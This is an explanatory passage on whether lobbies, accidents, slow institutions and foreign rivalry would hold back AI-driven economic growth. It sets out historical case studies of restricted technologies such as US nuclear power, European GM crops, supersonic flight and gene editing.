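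This reply assumes that the losers expect to receive their share. Shulman argues that they could, because if output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same fraction of it, everyone could be far richer than today. But a lawyer who loses her income this year needs money before that growth happens, and nobody can guarantee her a share of it. She has good reason to fight for the old rule until she receives one.

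The effect of organised resistance also depends on which work the groups can protect. Lawyers and doctors have licences, professional bodies and long experience of keeping outsiders away, while chemists and programmers usually don't need a licence to do research. Resistance from the professions would therefore slow the use of AI in courts and clinics much more than in laboratories. The neighbours of a proposed data centre are also a small group with a lot to lose, but they can slow AI research itself by blocking the building.

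Besiroglu gives a darker reason to expect that people who lose out from AI will fail to block it. If AI made most human labour nearly worthless, workers would lose much of their political power. AI's owners could put data centres far from cities, where sabotage is harder, and use AI to suppress protests. Those who profited from growth might then write the rules. Besiroglu calls this possibility very unfortunate, and Clancy calls it speculative. Workers would also lose this power late, since people would still have votes and bargaining power while AI was taking over the first jobs.

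### Accidents

A frightening failure could change politics faster than lobbying does. Erdil and Besiroglu say they can't rule out effective regulation, especially if AI systems fail in large and visible ways. They add that governments might not need to coordinate, because companies would slow down out of self-interest if AI became so unsafe that using it lost them money. Shulman's own account of nuclear power also shows that people can reject a good technology out of fear. Germany and Japan turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, even though he thinks an ordinary coal plant does more harm.

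The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that accidents matter most when people can trace the harm to a product. The self-driving-car company Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence, fell behind, and by April 2025 was due to shut down. Social media companies have had an easier time with regulators, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm they cause.

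But Cruise's trouble didn't end self-driving cars, because Waymo continued. An accident is more likely to hold back the whole technology if every company shares the fault, or if voters can't tell the careful companies from the reckless ones. A mistake in a research laboratory might attract no attention unless it harmed someone outside.

### Slow institutions

Even without organised opposition, people need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and deciding to adopt them. Factories did not get large productivity gains from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, and train and manage workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of improvement required driving on real roads and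 safety limited how fast companies could expand that driving.

Medicine has similar limits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. After that, even a hospital with no regulator would have had good reason to go slowly, so removing a law would not always remove the delay that seems to come from it.

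Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this view while accepting that AI is transformative and will continue to improve quickly. They expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, but also those who treat today's institutions as fixed. Their example of the second group's thinking is the common reply that AI can't cure most diseases quickly because clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are the bottleneck, but ask whether computer simulations or redesigned regulators could make testing faster. They don't predict that every barrier will last, and they would like to remove some.

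Besiroglu argues that AI might not spread as slowly as electricity did. Earlier machines automated small pieces of production, and companies had to rearrange everything else around them. An AI that could do whatever a person does might take over an existing job with much less rearrangement. Companies run by AI could also drive slower competitors out of business instead of waiting for them to adapt. This is plausible for factories and software firms, but competition can't remove a slow regulator, because no start-up can replace the FDA.

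Slow lawmaking can weaken barriers as well as preserve them. Shulman says that in an economy growing as fast as he imagines, holding elections every four or five years would be like having a British prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today. A legislature that far behind could neither repeal old rules nor pass new ones in time. He says governments that want the option of regulating AI would have to prepare years ahead, for example by tracking where advanced chips are. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise describe a US government in which too many people can veto a policy. Officials can sometimes bypass the legislature by stretching old powers. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted many evictions under an existing public-health law, but the Supreme Court ended the halt in 2021.

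Inertia would therefore slow the research that already needs permission and leave AI research mostly alone.

### What each side should expect to see

Clancy and Besiroglu each estimated how likely growth was to reach at least ten times its average rate over the past century, and stay there for at least a decade, once AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy said 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu said 65%. Regulation explains only part of the gap, because Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" that include missing data, slow experiments and people's preference for dealing with people. Besiroglu admitted that it was hard to be confident about regulation either way.

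Their forecasts may take decades to test, but the arguments also imply things that people could observe sooner.

| What happens | If barriers give way | If barriers last |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more profitable | Approvals get faster and exemptions multiply, especially where most money is at stake | Approval times hardly change, or grow as applications pile up |
| One country relaxes a rule and prospers | Others copy it within a few years | Others keep their rules and may refuse its products |
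| An AI system causes a serious accident | Restrictions are brief, or exempt the armed forces | Licences and bans outlast the news coverage |
| AI does a licensed job better than people | The human-only rule goes, despite lobbying | The profession keeps the rule and wins new ones |
| A rival country pulls ahead | Governments weaken safety rules to catch up | Governments fund research but leave the rules alone |

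A single repeal would be weak evidence that barriers give way to pressure, since governments relax rules for many reasons. Evidence on whether delays get shorter as a technology becomes more valuable would be more informative, and Erdil and Besiroglu list this among their open questions. If approval takes as long for the most profitable uses of AI as for the least profitable ones, large incentives weaken barriers less than Shulman expects.

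Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest watching how fast people adopt AI for work where mistakes can do serious harm. In April 2025 they saw the United States and China competing hard to build models, but no matching rush to use AI carelessly. If a government let AI prescribe medicines unsupervised because a rival had done so, that would be strong evidence against their view.

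## Does foreign rivalry weaken resistance at home?

Shulman expects the fear of falling behind militarily to overcome barriers that money alone might not. This would require governments that feel threatened from abroad to side with a new technology against its opponents at home. Economists and political scientists have looked for this pattern in the history of railways, telephones and patents. Most of them find it, but they measure a modest effect, and hardly any of the evidence is about governments repealing laws.

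### What the opponents can do

In the fifteenth century, the scribes' guild of Paris delayed the arrival of printing in the city by 20 years. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, collect such cases and try to measure how much this kind of resistance matters. Nobody has records of lobbying over two centuries, so they use an indirect test. Producers of an older technology have reason to oppose its replacement, while a technology with no predecessor has few opponents. If lobbies matter, a political system in which lobbying for protection costs little should slow technologies with a predecessor more than others.

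Comin and Hobijn find that lobbies slow the spread of new technologies, using data on 20 technologies in 23 advanced countries. Technologies with a predecessor lagged behind the others where courts were ineffective, where the military ruled, or where there was no effective democratic executive. Comparing technologies within a country helps to rule out the possibility that badly governed countries are slow to adopt everything. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, quote Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbies account for 50% of the observed variation in how technologies spread, though this doesn't mean that lobbies halve the speed at which a typical technology spreads.

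The lobbies in this research are producers defending their sales. Radiologists facing software that reads scans fit that description quite well. People who live near a data centre don't, because they object to noise and fumes and have no rival product to protect. When an AI company automates its own research, it mostly displaces its own staff, who have no regulator to appeal to.

### When rulers block progress

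In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block progress when they fear it will remove them from power, which they call the political replacement effect. They doubt that lost income is the main reason for blocking a technology, because a group that holds power could let the technology in and tax the winners. Once it loses power, it can no longer tax them, and nobody can credibly promise beforehand to compensate it.

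In their model a ruler decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α, and the citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. Incumbents have an advantage μ. Blocking the technology preserves a bigger advantage, γμ, because new industries enrich rivals and unsettle old arrangements. But blocking also annoys the citizens, who know that a new ruler would bring the technology in. The ruler's chances of staying in power are

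allow: 1/2 + μ

block: 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

where any result above 1 counts as 1 and any below 0 counts as 0. Staying in power is worth α times as much with the technology, since there is more output to tax. So the ruler allows it if α times the chance on the first line is at least as large as the chance on the second. The table works this out for a technology that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1), with γ = 2.

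| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if the ruler allows it | The same, times 1.1 | Chance of staying if the ruler blocks it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition (μ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| Fairly secure (μ = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Block |
| Very secure (μ = 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

A ruler with strong competitors risks losing power by disappointing the citizens, while a very secure ruler has nothing to fear from change. Rulers in between have reason to fear change, because their position is worth keeping and change could well end it.

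Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign enemy, who is more likely to conquer a country that has fallen behind. Suppose the fairly secure ruler faces a 20% risk of conquest after blocking the technology and a 12% risk after allowing it. Allowing it is now worth 0.77 × 0.88, or 0.68, and blocking it 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, so the ruler allows it. Even a 4% risk would be enough to change the ruler's decision if the technology removed that risk completely. But if γ were 2.5, blocking would give the ruler a 90% chance of staying, and no foreign threat in the model could make allowing the technology the better choice, because a 10% gain in output raises the chance of avoiding conquest by a tenth at most.

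The size of the gain therefore matters a great deal. In the basic model, no ruler with a non-negative μ would block a technology that doubled output, whether or not they faced a foreign enemy. That supports Shulman's argument, which assumes far larger gains. The result weakens once rulers have income that doesn't grow with technology, such as what Russian landowners got from their serfs. The more of this income they have, the more they would lose if they fell from power, and the more technologies they will block.

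### The nineteenth century

Russia is the best case for the theory that foreign rivalry weakens resistance at home. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the country built only one railway line under Nicholas I (1825–1855) because the state feared that factories and railways would bring revolutionary workers together. After Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor built railways, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system. The state's fear proved reasonable, since industrial workers helped make the revolution of 1905. Japan's leaders likewise turned to industry after an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853.

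Other countries industrialised without such a shock. Britain's landowners had the House of Lords to protect them, and they tolerated industry even though it lowered the value of their land. German landowners accepted it after 1848, when they allied with industrialists. American politicians faced too much political competition to block it. In Austria, Emperor Francis refused a steam railway for fear of revolution, and policy changed substantially only after the uprising of 1848, a domestic threat.

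Acemoglu and Robinson offer these histories as an interpretation of the record. They have no independent measure of how secure each elite felt, so they could explain any case that seems not to fit by deciding that its rulers were less secure than they looked. The Crimean defeat also weakened the tsar at home, which could by itself explain some of the reforms.

The same research also describes cases where foreign threats failed to overcome resistance at home. The Ottoman sultan Selim III began reforms in 1792, partly to strengthen his army against Russia. Judges, soldiers and big landholders combined to depose him in 1807. China tried to modernise after losing the Opium War in 1842, but for decades its government kept foreigners out of mining and railway building. A ruler facing a foreign threat may have a reason to override opponents but lack the power to do so.

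### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad test the idea with far more data. They follow 20 technologies, from ships and telegrams to computers and mobile phones, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each country and year, they calculate how fast the number of units per person grew. They drop a technology once it becomes outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrives doesn't count as falling behind.

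They don't measure threat directly. They assume that countries feel more pressure when power is spread among many states than when a few dominate. Each state's power is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. They combine the shares π of n states into a single number for each year:

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

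This index is 0 if all states have equal power and 1 if one state has all of it. In a world of 100 states, it would be 0.70 if two of them shared all the power equally and 0.30 if ten did. Its actual value has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over a decade, use per person would grow by about 72% instead of 52%. The estimate compares each technology in each country with itself over time and accounts for wars, civil wars, democracy and how close a country is to places that already use the technology.

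The result holds for major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe, and in the twentieth century alone. It also holds when Milner and Solstad leave out each country's own contribution to concentration, or control for world military spending. Dropping televisions and cash machines, which have little military use, makes the effect about 20% larger, as one would expect if the motive were security. Past changes in concentration also help predict adoption, but not the reverse.

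There are still reasons for caution. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the more than 80,000 observations cover only 188 different years of world politics, and many other things changed over those years. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* also uses a different measure, the number of alliances that could give a group of great powers a majority of their combined strength. After allowing for the spread of democracy, this measure has no clear link with the worldwide pace of adoption. When the worldwide model includes the previous year's pace, the estimated immediate effect of concentration shrinks from −0.352 to −0.066, though some of the difference may build up over later years.

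Milner and Solstad also looked at invention, which is closer to research, and found no link between concentration and how quickly people invented the 20 technologies in the study.

### Threat and invention

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor thinks threats explain invention. *National Innovation Rates* (Taylor 2007) surveys two decades of research on the laws and policies that are supposed to make countries inventive. Case studies had suggested 20 to 30 of them, but none worked consistently. For example, strong antitrust enforcement seemed to help the United States, while Japan did well with weak enforcement.

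Taylor's alternative is "creative insecurity". He argues that new technology creates losers, who turn to politics to stop it, and that a government will oppose them only if it worries more about enemies abroad than about conflict at home. The foreign threat can be economic as well as military, since a country that imports its food and fuel needs exports to pay for them. *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* scores countries from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war lower the score, while imported food and energy and a long history of foreign conflict raise it. Countries with higher scores tended to produce more valuable patents per person between 1970 and 2010.

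Some of those ingredients could affect invention whether or not a country faces foreign enemies. A country with little inequality and few strikes may invent more because it has better schools and calmer workplaces. Taylor also reports that more serious military disputes went with higher innovation between 1975 and 1995, but none of the correlations on his chart exceeds 0.35, which would account for about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries. According to a review of his book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), Taylor presents his case studies as checks on whether the theory is plausible, not as definitive tests.

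In *Innovation and Threats*, Brummer (2022) uses regressions to test Taylor's theory. He measures the threat to a country by the power of states whose foreign policies differ markedly from its own, and innovation by patents. In his dissertation, *International Relations and National Innovation* (Brummer, 2020), the patent counts are per person, weighted by citations, and run from 1974 to 2001 or 2008. More threatened countries innovated more, both in general and in military technology. In the dissertation, he also concludes that threats, alliances and innovation each influence the others. A country that invents better weapons may alarm its neighbours, so part of the correlation could come from innovation increasing threats.

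Research on companies, however, suggests that geopolitical risk and defence spending can reduce innovation. ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation* describes a study in which a 1% rise in geopolitical risk reduced the number of patents a company filed the next year by 0.18%. Companies also became more cautious, filing fewer patents in new and rapidly changing fields. *Crowding Out Innovation* (2026) finds that company R&D falls after unexpected US defence spending, particularly at firms that rely on outside finance, because government borrowing competes with theirs.

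These findings and Brummer's can both be true if companies hold back in the first years of a crisis while governments build up science over decades. But that would weaken the case that a threat speeds up research quickly. Much of today's AI research takes place in companies that need enormous amounts of outside money.

### From railways to permits

None of these studies counts repealed laws. A country can lay more track or file more patents without repealing any, and Milner and Solstad concede that they need finer data on what governments decided. A better test of Shulman's claim, which none of the work described here attempts, would combine Milner and Solstad's approach with Comin and Hobijn's. If foreign threats defeat lobbies, technologies with a predecessor should catch up with the others when threats increase.

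Milner and Solstad do examine one decision closely, Sweden's decision to fund railways. Parliament had refused to pay for them for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments, which supporters compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

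Sweden's railways are weak evidence that foreign rivalry overcomes domestic resistance, because what had been holding them up was a lack of money. A Swedish count had obtained royal permission to build them in 1845 and again in 1847–48, but couldn't raise the capital either time. The war brought money to a project that already had a permit. It didn't convert the opponents, and large landowners went on resisting railways for decades. The concentration of world power also fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Either the average effect understates what a nearby war can do, or Sweden had other reasons to build.

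An American government that feared China could respond in the same way, by paying for chips and power stations while leaving the Clean Air Act and the FDA alone. Or it could relax rules only where the armed forces had an interest. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a historian's judgement that early nineteenth-century Prussia cared only about industry "with military utility" and did little for the rest. If governments behaved like this today, cyber research would get its electricity sooner, but a new arthritis drug would take as long as ever to approve. These studies barely cover the more drastic step of openly suspending rules in wartime.

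The theories also concern rulers, such as a tsar, who could lose power if their country lost a war. A county commissioner who rejects a data centre faces no such risk, and may well lose the next election by approving it. Judges resemble the ruler in the model even less, as the Justice Department found when it cited national security in the xAI case. Comin and Hobijn found that independent legislatures slowed the spread of technologies that replaced older ones.

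The models describe voters badly for a different reason. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens always want the new technology and punish a ruler who withholds it. That assumption is more realistic for a cure for cancer than for a gas turbine. If many voters dislike AI, political competition could make politicians restrict it. Milner and Solstad's model is more flexible, because some consumers can oppose the technology and some firms can support it. In this model, a foreign threat makes everyone a little more willing to accept the technology, but its effect on a hostile public depends on how likely people think a conflict is.

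Rivalry can also create barriers. Milner and Solstad say their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as chipmaking machines, because leading states try to keep it from others. A few dominant powers can do this together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. American controls on selling advanced chips to China slow Chinese research because the United States regards China as a threat.

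## Which past restrictions on valuable technologies lasted?

Individual cases can show, at least roughly, how long a government will keep a restriction that is costing it money, which counts of railways and patents can't. The most useful case is civil nuclear power in the United States. No federal law ever banned it, but regulators and courts made reactors slower and more expensive to build. For 35 years after 1978, no company started building a reactor that it went on to finish.

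### How American reactors became expensive

One early jump in reactor costs began with a lawsuit. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, was neglecting a new law on environmental reviews. In 1971 a federal appeals court agreed. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its rules. Reactors finished after that took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more than earlier ones.

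A much larger jump followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, temporarily stopped issuing new licences. It then introduced hundreds of new requirements, many of which also applied to plants already under construction. In a 2016 analysis by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, cited by the Breakthrough Institute, the median cost of plants that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later was 2.8 times that of earlier plants. These plants also took 2.2 times as long to build.

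Changing a half-built nuclear plant costs far more than changing its design before construction. Workers may have to tear out finished pipes, and other crews wait while engineers redo their calculations. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke argues that after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to order such changes raised costs more than any other regulatory power. No federal regulator has an equivalent power over gas plants.

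Delay itself also raises costs, because a company pays interest for years before it sells any electricity. If it borrows at 8% and spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period, interest adds about $1.1 billion if the work takes five years and $3 billion if it takes 11. The 2.8-fold increase excludes interest. With interest included, a plant in this example would cost about 3.7 times as much as before.

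AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that limits on construction gave companies too little practice to learn how to build reactors cheaply, which left reactors uncompetitive. If so, part of the damage would remain even if the NRC repealed the rules.

### How much of the increase did regulation cause?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear reactors to safety oversight. Its case study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), gives a similar figure, with reactors begun in the late 1970s costing nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. But that figure is the increase from all causes, and wages, management and design also changed over those years.

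Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. Using data on 107 American plants, they found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, and for three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

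They then split the cost of one standard plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Engineers constantly revising plans to satisfy new rules could explain this, but so could bad management. Interviews with workers suggested that they got nothing useful done in 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were crowded, or crews got in each other's way.

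Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the airtight shell around a nuclear reactor, became more expensive to build between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase directly to safety oversight on the construction site. Regulation's full share was probably higher, because the 30% excludes any loss of morale among workers caused by changing rules, as well as the cost of making the steel shell five times thicker so that natural air flow could cool the reactor in an emergency. The building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so these findings may not apply to the rest of the plant.

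The comparison of plants before and after Three Mile Island may instead overstate the accident's effect on costs. Projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so some of the later plants would have been expensive without the accident. Costs had also started rising before either jump. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes an increase of 15–20% in the year to March 1968. Some of that came from safety requirements, but some came from wages, materials and interest rates, which also affected coal and oil plants.

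The Cato Institute usually opposes regulation, but its *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* says that the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of management and design. Some of the rules responded to accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama.

Reactor construction costs have fallen in some other countries. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that South Korea's latest reactor cost about 40% less to build than its first. China's costs fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,300. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has independently verified the figures from these countries. Both countries have state-owned industries that build reactors one after another, so their regulators may not be the reason costs fell.

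Rules that changed during construction probably caused a large part of the jump after 1979, but nobody has a good estimate of how large. More recent projects suggest that faster approval wouldn't have been enough. The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, opened seven years late and more than $16 billion over their estimated cost, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Vogtle 3 took about ten years to build after it was licensed. Concrete work at Vogtle and at a similar, abandoned project in South Carolina went 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

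### What countries gave up

AI Impacts estimates that American nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal if plants cost the same to build as in South Korea. Using it instead of coal for a fifth of the country's electricity would save Americans $16 billion a year, about 4% of what they spend on electricity. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing, so the financial case for nuclear power largely disappeared once gas became cheap.

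The benefits to health and the climate are much larger. Replacing that much coal would avoid about 20,000 early deaths and $30 billion of climate damage a year. At $10 million per life, near the values US agencies use, the total gain would be almost $250 billion, or a little under 1% of American output. But a utility can't charge for cleaner air, and the people who would have lived longer don't know who they are. The tenfold rise in output that Shulman considers possible would be about a thousand times larger than this gain, and companies could collect a much larger share of it.

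The harm from giving up nuclear power was easier to see in Germany, because its reactors already existed. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all. According to one estimate cited by AI Impacts, closing the first half added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people each year. The benefits from less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Neighboring France was getting about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, but its success didn't persuade Germany to keep its reactors.

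Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost over €50 billion and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected the plan. A rich democracy can therefore keep a restriction for decades, even after its government has called it a costly mistake, at least when the cost is around €2 billion a year.

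### The American push since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders to speed up nuclear power. In one of them, quoted in George Mason University's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Executive Order 14300* (2025), he called abundant energy a matter of national and economic security, and argued that nuclear power could supply industries such as AI and free America from dependence on rivals.

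That White House order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. Caps on the hourly fees it collects from applicants are supposed to enforce the deadline. The NRC also had to rewrite all its regulations. A separate order directed the Department of Energy to get at least three new reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026.

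| Target | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three advanced reactors reach criticality | July 4, 2026 | Met. Four did, at essentially zero power |
| NRC proposes its new rules | February 23, 2026 | Missed. The broad reactor overhaul came out in September |
| NRC finishes the new rules | November 23, 2026 | Missed. Some are final, but the work will run well into 2027 |
| Decisions on new reactors within 18 months | Applies to each application | Too early to judge |
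| Nuclear capacity quadruples | 2050 | Too early to judge |

The Department of Energy met its target because it could authorise the test reactors itself, without a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that Antares Nuclear's reactor reached criticality on June 4, Valar Atomics' on June 18, Deployable Energy's on June 30 and Aalo's just after midnight on July 4, only eight months after Aalo broke ground. Deployable Energy's reactor was part of a sister scheme, so without Aalo the pilot programme would have had only two reactors and missed the target.

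These reactors don't yet supply anyone with electricity. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that Valar had aimed to produce power by July 4 but settled for a test with almost no measurable output before raising the power. The Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the programme as a way to find design problems before a company builds a full-size plant. That seems right, since expensive surprises during construction were a large part of the old problem. But Aalo still needs a licence from the NRC before it can sell reactors to data centres.

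The NRC has moved more slowly. It proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*) almost seven months after the deadline. Four days later its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already made some important rules final. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets companies reuse data from government test reactors when they apply for commercial licences. Applicants must still meet every existing safety requirement and explain how their commercial design differs from the test reactor, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In November the agency set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. The National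 Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency dropped a proposal to limit which non-lawyers could represent opponents.

Another rule would limit an independent safety committee to the reviews that the law requires. It will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

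Although the president wanted to remove slow procedures quickly, he still had to follow slow procedures to do it. The data rule took six months from proposal to final text, partly because the NRC had to answer over 130 public comments. Cutting the regulator's staff may slow it further. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

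AI was only one reason for this push. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 to reduce some NRC fees, and the administration wanted energy independence anyway. The government has also provided money, and *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports plans for $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors. New reactors could also provoke new opposition. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may refuse plants if they bear the risks while technology companies get most of the benefit.

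After about 50 years, strong demand for electricity and worries about security have led to an exemption for test reactors and a partial rewrite of the rules for commercial ones. It won't be clear whether regulation still blocks new nuclear power until power stations are completed.

### Modified crops and supersonic flight

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the EU had started approving modified products again, but mostly for import. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it is in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of crops it had approved, and more than half did.

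Europe's restriction on growing genetically modified crops has lasted partly because Europe avoids much of the cost. Its farmers get cheap feed by importing soya, most of it modified. They have lost sales to farmers in the Americas, but they receive subsidies and tariff protection. There is also no military need for insect-resistant maize. In December 2025, however, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the requirements, while keeping those requirements for older kinds of modification.

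The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because sonic booms rattled windows and frightened people. The ban did not cover the air force's supersonic fighters, but it limited Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, mostly to transatlantic routes. A country with looser rules could not capture the market between New York and Los Angeles, because any aircraft on that route had to fly over the United States.

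The economic loss from the US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land is hard to estimate. Concorde used enormous amounts of fuel, and only the British and French national airlines flew it regularly. Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971, two years before the ban. Without the ban, a larger market might have led companies to develop better aircraft, or supersonic planes might have lost money over land too.

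In June 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal its 52-year-old ban on civilian supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise limit. Five months earlier the start-up Boom, which stood to gain from repeal, had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. The flight showed that the original reason for the ban, the noise of sonic booms, had become weaker.

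### Gene editing and Britain's export bans

Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. Many countries prohibited it before anyone could do it safely. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

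China tightened its laws instead of treating He as a pioneer in a field where it was ahead, but it gave up little by doing so. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos. Editing for intelligence or strength would be unreliable, since thousands of genes are involved, and a government would wait 20 years for the first adults. American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025, and if their methods work, countries will face a harder choice than China did.

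Britain's bans on exporting textile technology failed, even though Parliament kept them for decades. In the 1770s and 1780s, Parliament outlawed the export of many kinds of textile machinery and the tools for making them. Older laws already barred skilled workers from leaving to practise their trades abroad. Parliament wanted to keep Britain's industrial lead, and other countries had much to gain by copying the technology.

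In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America with the designs memorized. Within about two years he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Another emigrant, William Cockerill, built wool machinery in what is now Belgium, and his family later founded one of Europe's largest engineering works. Smugglers also shipped machines in parts.

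Parliament ended its ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and lifted the last controls on machinery exports in 1843, by which time British machine-makers wanted to sell abroad. The laws probably slowed the spread of some machines. But customs officers could search crates much more easily than they could stop mechanics from taking their knowledge abroad, and Britain's rivals needed only a few emigrants to start training their own workers.

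### Why the list of cases can mislead

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. Collecting examples is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it tends to turn up the memorable successes, so it can't show how often restraint fails.

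AI Impacts' most striking example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading particles high in the atmosphere. It estimates the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. A single rich country could afford it, yet none has tried, and scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. However, the country that paid would share the benefit with everyone else, and its neighbours might blame it for droughts. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would benefit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

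In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons that countries built and forget those they abandoned. His examples include radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered. In a comment on an online forum, Maas mentions a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he had yet to analyse.

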